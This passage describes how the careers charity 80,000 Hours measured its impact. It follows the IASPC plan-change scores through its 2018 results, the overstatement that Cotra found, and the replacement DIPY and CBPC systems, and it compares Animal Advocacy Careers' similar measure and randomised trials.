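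Jan explained that the concern was mainly about other people using the measure. Lempel's reply is a good defence of how staff chose scores, but readers could see only the short published examples. Other organisations did borrow the idea. 80,000 Hours had noted in 2017 that the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, had adopted its plan-change metric. Nobody in the discussion had data on how many groups or graduates had followed the scores, and Oehm was unsure how common the preference was. Oehm also suggested that it could have other causes, because a job at a well-known organisation was the easiest way to show commitment and people heard about these vacancies more often.

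### Results and plans in 2018

For 2018, staff expected about 1,100 points if they made only modest efforts, and set a target of 2,200. They recognised that reaching the target depended heavily on luck. A single change rated 1000 would nearly have closed the gap, adding at least as much as a hundred extra changes rated 10. They put the chance of finding a change rated 1000 at 25–50%.

They did not find one, and missed the target by 487 points. The total of 1,713 was also below the 2017 total, but 31% above it if the change rated 1000 is excluded from 2017. The best result was ten new changes rated 100, as many as the charity had recorded in all previous years. These ten supplied more than half of the year's points. About half of them owed a lot to articles and one-on-one advice, which 80,000 Hours could expand, rather than to personal contact with its founders.

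The number of smaller changes fell, from 50 to 38 for those rated 10 and from 632 to 487 for those rated 1. 80,000 Hours thought it had made less effort to track the 1s. It had also probably applied a stricter standard to the 10s, which it guessed had lowered their number by about 20%. Under the 2017 standard there might have been about 47, so most of the fall in 10s could come from the scoring. Each hour of advice might also have been leading to fewer changes, and staff had not tracked their hours well enough to rule this out.

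Staff also began to give negative scores when the charity had made someone's career worse or the person had done harm. They recorded four changes at −1 in 2018 and one at −10, which they assigned to 2016. They also lowered the scores of seven people previously rated 10. These corrections removed a known bias from the totals, but people who had a bad experience were probably harder to find than grateful people. The 2018 tables left out changes rated 0.1.

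80,000 Hours advised 217 people during the year, while 3,800 joined its waiting list for advice and more than 1,000 were still on it in December. Staff estimated that about 10% of those who signed up were the people they most wanted to advise, such as computer science graduates from leading universities who had read about AI safety and wanted help choosing a graduate programme.

80,000 Hours planned to grow from about 13 staff to 25 in three years, including up to ten advisers and headhunters. Within five years, it aimed to record 10,000 points a year, with a range of 3,000 to 30,000, including about 30 changes a year rated 100 or more, three times as many as in 2018. Staff expected one additional year of advice to take 2.3 years of staff time, including support from colleagues, and to produce the equivalent of six or seven changes rated 100. Each would therefore take about 0.35 staff-years,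 somewhat better than the charity's average to date.

The average is 27 years of staff time divided by about 6,000 points, or 0.45 staff-years per 100 points. 80,000 Hours thought that a typical change rated 100 added at least a year of work on a top problem, after allowing for what would have happened anyway, and that this work was about as effective as its own staff's. On these figures, the benefit was more than twice the staff time spent. The review also gives a financial cost of $45,000 per 100 points, but its totals of $3.2 million and about 6,000 points imply about $53,000.

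The comparison assumes that 100 points always represent the same amount of good. Only about a third of the points came from changes rated 100, and by the 2017 dollar values, a hundred changes rated 1 were worth less than half as much as one rated 100. Applying those values to every category raises the labour required to about 0.55 staff-years, which still leaves a benefit of about 1.8 times the labour. 80,000 Hours had also left out future changes from work it had already done, and it expected that work to bring in about 1,000 points a year even if it cut back sharply. The estimate of a year or more of extra work was the larger risk. If the true figure were six months, the benefit would be less than the labour required. Staff did not re-examine the rated-100 cases until 2019.

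## Why the metric was dropped and what replaced it, 2019 to 2026

The re-examination began when Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the funder Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some credited the charity with a significantly smaller role than it had claimed, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the charity's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

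80,000 Hours then reviewed its old cases. It concluded that it had too readily credited itself with causing trajectory changes, especially among people with ties to effective altruism, whom others in the movement often help to change careers anyway. Five changes it had rated 100 or more failed its new standard, which it believed was similar to Cotra's. It called taking too much credit the most important mistake it had found that year, but was unsure how far to lower its estimates.

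By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded about twenty changes rated 100, so the five that failed were roughly a quarter of the total. Those failures cannot explain the whole overstatement. Even if the five were worth nothing, the other fifteen must have been worth on average a third less than staff had thought for the combined value of all twenty to be halved.

Cotra's figure is itself a judgement based on some of the top cases, and respondents were still guessing what careers they would otherwise have had. But Cotra went back to the people themselves, who may have been franker with a funder than with the charity that had helped them, whereas Beckstead had only spot-checked documents in 2017. Coefficient Giving did not withdraw its funding, and its *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* lists ongoing support for 80,000 Hours among its major grants.

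### What a speed-up is worth

By November 2017, 80,000 Hours had recorded 100 plan changes rated 10 or higher. Assuming the people who made them each had 30 years of work ahead, the charity added 3,000 years of work in better careers if none of them would have made the move without its help, but only 200 if all of them would have made it two years later.

The real group was probably a mixture. If 50 of the 100 were trajectory changes and the rest were two-year speed-ups, the gain was 1,600 years. If only 21 were trajectory changes, it was about 800. Staff could therefore have overstated their impact by a factor of two by putting the chance of a trajectory change at 50% when it was about 21%, without any single case looking obviously wrong.

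80,000 Hours also found that it had overvalued speed-ups, because it had not properly allowed for the skills and contacts people would have gained by moving later. Maya, the invented graduate, gains 8 units by entering health policy two years early. If two more years in consulting would have made her 2% better at health policy for the remaining 38 years of her career, moving early also loses her 3.8 units. If they would have made her 5% better, it loses her 9.5, for a net loss of 1.5 units.

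Speed-ups can still be valuable. The *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reports that donors and researchers typically valued a speed-up of one to three years in entering a job rated 100 at over $1 million in donations. But such valuations are uncertain too. In 2018, 80,000 Hours said it should have been more sceptical of its survey of what organisations would pay for recent hires, partly because it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time new recruits take up.

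Cotra's estimate matters most for the comparison with staff time. The 2018 figures implied about 2.2 years of extra work on top problems for each year the charity's staff worked. For illustration, halving the benefit would reduce this to about 1.1 years, close to break-even. This assumes that the overstatement was the same for small changes, which Cotra did not check. It also assumes that a change rated 100 was worth exactly one year of work, although 80,000 Hours had said it was worth at least one.

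### Other reasons for dropping IASPC

80,000 Hours also admitted that its estimates of opportunity cost were conceptually confused in a way that probably made its work look more cost-effective than it was. It said that its scoring standards were unclear, so similar changes could get different scores. It acknowledged that its case studies often sounded more optimistic than staff intended, and that it had not investigated the top changes thoroughly enough.

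Better scoring might have fixed some of this, but many donors had not found IASPC useful despite the significant effort the charity had put into it, and it often did little to help staff choose between projects. 80,000 Hours (2020) prepared its 2019 review five months before publishing it in April 2020. It waited because it wanted to hear from its largest donors first and give other supporters a full account of its funding.

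### Two replacements

80,000 Hours devoted about one full-time staff member's time in 2019 to building two new systems. One examines the few "top plan changes" that staff think account for most of the total value. The other counts "criteria-based plan changes" (CBPCs), a wider group of changes that meet fixed conditions.

For a top plan change, staff write a detailed case study. They usually interview the person and others who can judge their work. In one year, a third party did the interviews to reduce the pressure to give flattering answers. Staff also designed a new template with more detailed questions about other influences and what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. They no longer take it at face value when someone simply says that 80,000 Hours changed their career direction.

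Staff then estimate the value in DIPYs, which probably stands for "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years". Todd described the underlying quantity as extra years of labour in top problem areas, adjusted for impact. A simple version of such a calculation, with invented numbers, might start with ten years of Maya's work at the height of her abilities:

- **Impact:** her job is half as valuable as the standard job, which leaves 5 years.
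- **Discounting:** much of the work comes later, when it is worth less, which leaves 4 years.
- **Counterfactual:** there is a 25% chance that she would never have made the move without the advice, which leaves 1 year.

The result is easier to interpret than 100 points, because a donor can compare it directly with the staff time spent. But it depends just as much on judgement. If another staff member put the chance in the last step at 50%, Maya's change would be worth twice as much.

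CBPCs require fewer judgements than IASPC. In the 2022 survey, a change counted if the person had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. This excludes people who have only announced a new plan, whom IASPC could include. Staff hoped the system would be quicker, more consistent, easier for donors to check and less delayed than IASPC. They also roughly estimated the value of a random sample of CBPCs to compare them with the top changes.

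The rule counts someone with a 30% chance of not changing otherwise as much as someone with a 95% chance, and a modest job as much as an outstanding one. 80,000 Hours was not sure that CBPCs tracked the top changes well enough to guide its priorities, and it thought the two systems together still missed a substantial part of its impact.

### Results in 2020 and 2022

In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours added 12 top plan changes and removed one that no longer met the criteria. It also recorded 188 criteria-based plan changes (CBPCs). Todd's estimate of plan changes per staff member in 2018 and 2019 fell by 20% from the year before, while the estimate for 2016 and 2017 rose.

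80,000 Hours concluded that it had caused fewer plan changes in both 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. Staff did not know why 2017 had been so good. Their main hypothesis was that fast growth from 2015 to 2017 had brought in a new audience, including many people ready to change careers, and that this could happen only once.

Some of the later shortfall may have come from weaker tracking. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage, which cut new subscriptions by about 40% for eight months. People who change their plans are much more likely to complete the impact survey if they receive the newsletter, so 80,000 Hours could have caused changes it never heard about.

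The 2022 user survey had 2,138 respondents, according to Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours. About half, 1,021 people, said the charity had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria for a CBPC. If all 266 had been exactly at the 30% threshold, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the changes. The true figure is higher if many were well above the threshold, but any estimate relies on the kind of self-reported counterfactual that Cotra had found unreliable.

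Staff read the 266 responses and judged 19 to be the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and 69 to be moderately impressive. About two-thirds fell into neither group, so the total alone was a poor guide to value. The responses also helped 80,000 Hours decide to publish a new edition of its 2017 career guide in 2023. The charity had stopped prioritising it in 2019, but more than a quarter of the people with CBPCs who had discovered 80,000 Hours in 2021 or 2022 named the guide as an influence.

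Only 26 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had reduced their impact, mostly by demoralising them or leading them into jobs that suited them badly. Koehler accepted that, because of selection effects, the ratio of good to bad outcomes shouldn't be taken at face value. One former donor, once among the charity's largest, worried about people who stop giving to pursue a more important job, fail to get one, and end up doing neither. A survey of users could easily miss such people.

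### Which metric was in use?

In 2023, a reader asked 80,000 Hours whether it had replaced IASPC with DIPYs and then DIPYs with CBPCs. The staff member who had run impact evaluation until late 2022 answered that the organisation had adopted both DIPYs and CBPCs in 2019 and had not retired either. The confusion was understandable because the 2022 review had mentioned the case studies without saying that they produced DIPYs, and staff had last analysed them in 2020. 80,000 Hours added a note to the review.

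The same staff member considered DIPYs the closest the charity had come to a single measure of its impact, but not good enough to use the way a business uses revenue. The estimates came years late and took hundreds of hours to produce. Different raters often disagreed, and the same rater could give a different answer later. Most cases relied on people's answers to questions from 80,000 Hours staff, who may have received generous answers because they were the ones asking. Outsiders could not check the case studies because they were confidential. DIPYs also covered only a small fraction of the charity's impact and left out side effects, such as its influence on the culture of effective altruism. Koehler later called them "very rough" and said staff did not give them much weight.

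An outside researcher objected that the adjustment for impact could outweigh everything else. If a donor thinks AI safety work is a hundred times as valuable as another cause, a few AI careers will determine the total. For a donor who thinks some of this work speeds up dangerous technology, the same careers could make the total negative. Better interviews about what people would otherwise have done cannot settle that disagreement.

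The value of a plan change can also fall long after it happens. 80,000 Hours had presented Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as a positive example of earning to give until FTX collapsed in November 2022. In another case, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research, and the person advised later regretted publishing work because it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies. Staff would need to revisit old cases regularly to catch such reversals.

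80,000 Hours used six sources of evidence in its 2022 review instead of relying on one number: case studies, its user survey, data on how people used its services, impressions of the quality of its work, and two outside surveys. The outside surveys were the EA Survey of people in effective altruism and Open Philanthropy's survey of people working to improve the long-term future. They avoid the problem of the charity questioning its own users, but a respondent naming 80,000 Hours as important doesn't establish what would have happened without it.

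### Measurement after the turn to AI

The review of 2023 to mid-2025 mostly reports "lead metrics", measures of activity that staff expect to lead to career changes later. 80,000 Hours (2025) kept the review short because it was not fundraising, and warned that this made the review more positive than it would otherwise have been. The review's main tables do not include DIPYs or CBPCs.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
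|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Annual cost | $3.15 million | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Average usefulness rating of calls (1–7) | 5.91 | 5.88 | 6.03 |
| Clicks on job vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
| Newsletter subscribers | 179,337 | 279,037 | 562,535 |

These numbers are quick to collect, but they can grow faster than impact does. Newsletter subscribers doubled between 2022 and 2024, and paid marketing met or exceeded expectations on average. In spring 2025, an impact analysis suggested that the advertisements were not attracting the most promising users as cheaply as staff wanted. The charity, which had spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

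A lead metric can also fall when a programme improves. Todd had said earlier that calls with people above a certain quality bar seemed to be a good proxy for the value of the career changes advising caused. 80,000 Hours has since raised its bar for applicants, which reduced the number of calls by about 20%. If the remaining calls are better targeted, the total number of calls will understate what advising achieves.

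Two programmes also report the jobs people found. Staff knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity, such as a grant, through the job board in 2024, and thought the true number could be up to three times as high. The 142 includes any who would have seen the same vacancy elsewhere.

The "sourcing" programme, which sends employers lists of possible candidates, applies a stricter test. From its restart in 2023 to the 2025 review, it ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference. In 15 cases from 2025, the candidate had not applied by another route and the employer was not otherwise considering them. 80,000 Hours said these roles would probably have gone unfilled. The test is good evidence that the employer would not otherwise have hired that person, but weaker evidence that the role would have gone unfilled, because the employer might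 have hired a runner-up, a problem Jan had raised in 2018.

The charity's new focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI) also changed what it counts as success. Koehler explained that any organisation has to aim for some proxy for doing good. The proxy at 80,000 Hours changed from career changes in any of several causes to helping people work on making AGI go well. Staff now have less need to compare AI safety with causes such as global health. They still have to judge whether a particular job makes AI safer, and Koehler has acknowledged that the charity could be wrong about when people should work at AI companies.

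When it announced the change, 80,000 Hours (2025) said it planned to identify signs that would show the strategy was going wrong. It has also hired a full-time strategic analysis lead to study the impact of its programmes.

### A similar measure and a randomised trial

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving the lives of animals, adopted a measure much like IASPC in 2021. Its *Appendix* defines one "ICAP" as the impact of taking a top candidate "from seemingly nowhere" to an average job at a high-impact animal charity. Staff consider how many people changed careers, how likely those people were to enter the animal advocacy movement anyway, and how much value they add. They compare the total with the money and staff time spent.

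The charity found ICAPs useful for comparing programmes because they distinguish finding someone for a hard-to-fill director's post from helping junior staff who were already planning to move. The system's designer has said it shares the main weakness of DIPYs, which is that outsiders may reject the judgements about which work matters.

Animal Advocacy Careers also tested career advice in randomised trials, which 80,000 Hours had only considered doing in 2014. One trial tested a careers call of about an hour, similar to those at 80,000 Hours, and the other tested a nine-week online course. Staff offered the service to about half of the applicants, chosen at random, and told the rest that they could not provide it. Six months after people applied, the organisation surveyed them about their attitudes, plans, actions and expected impact.

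| | Careers call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited to take part | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least 10%, and 42 completed all of it |

People who were offered a call scored 1.05 points higher than the control group on career-related actions. About one in ten more of them reported, for example, a new job they thought would help them do more for animals. They also scored 0.48 points higher on expected impact, equivalent to a quarter of them moving up one step on the answer scale. The course's clearest gain was 0.67 points on career plans. Neither service had much effect on attitudes.

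These results are weak evidence that the services worked. More people in the control groups than in the treatment groups failed to complete the second survey, so comparing those who did was no longer fair. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they had applied, a method that does not depend on who answers a survey. Staff found the results promising, though rating the jobs was subjective and many people had not had time to change jobs.

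A small trial is also a poor way to find the rare changes that 80,000 Hours thinks account for most of the value. If one call in fifty led to a top plan change, 62 calls would produce about one, too few to distinguish from chance. A larger trial with a long follow-up could separate speed-ups from trajectory changes by showing whether the control group later made the same moves. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advice and held 1,317 calls, so it could choose randomly among applicants near its cut-off without advising fewer people.
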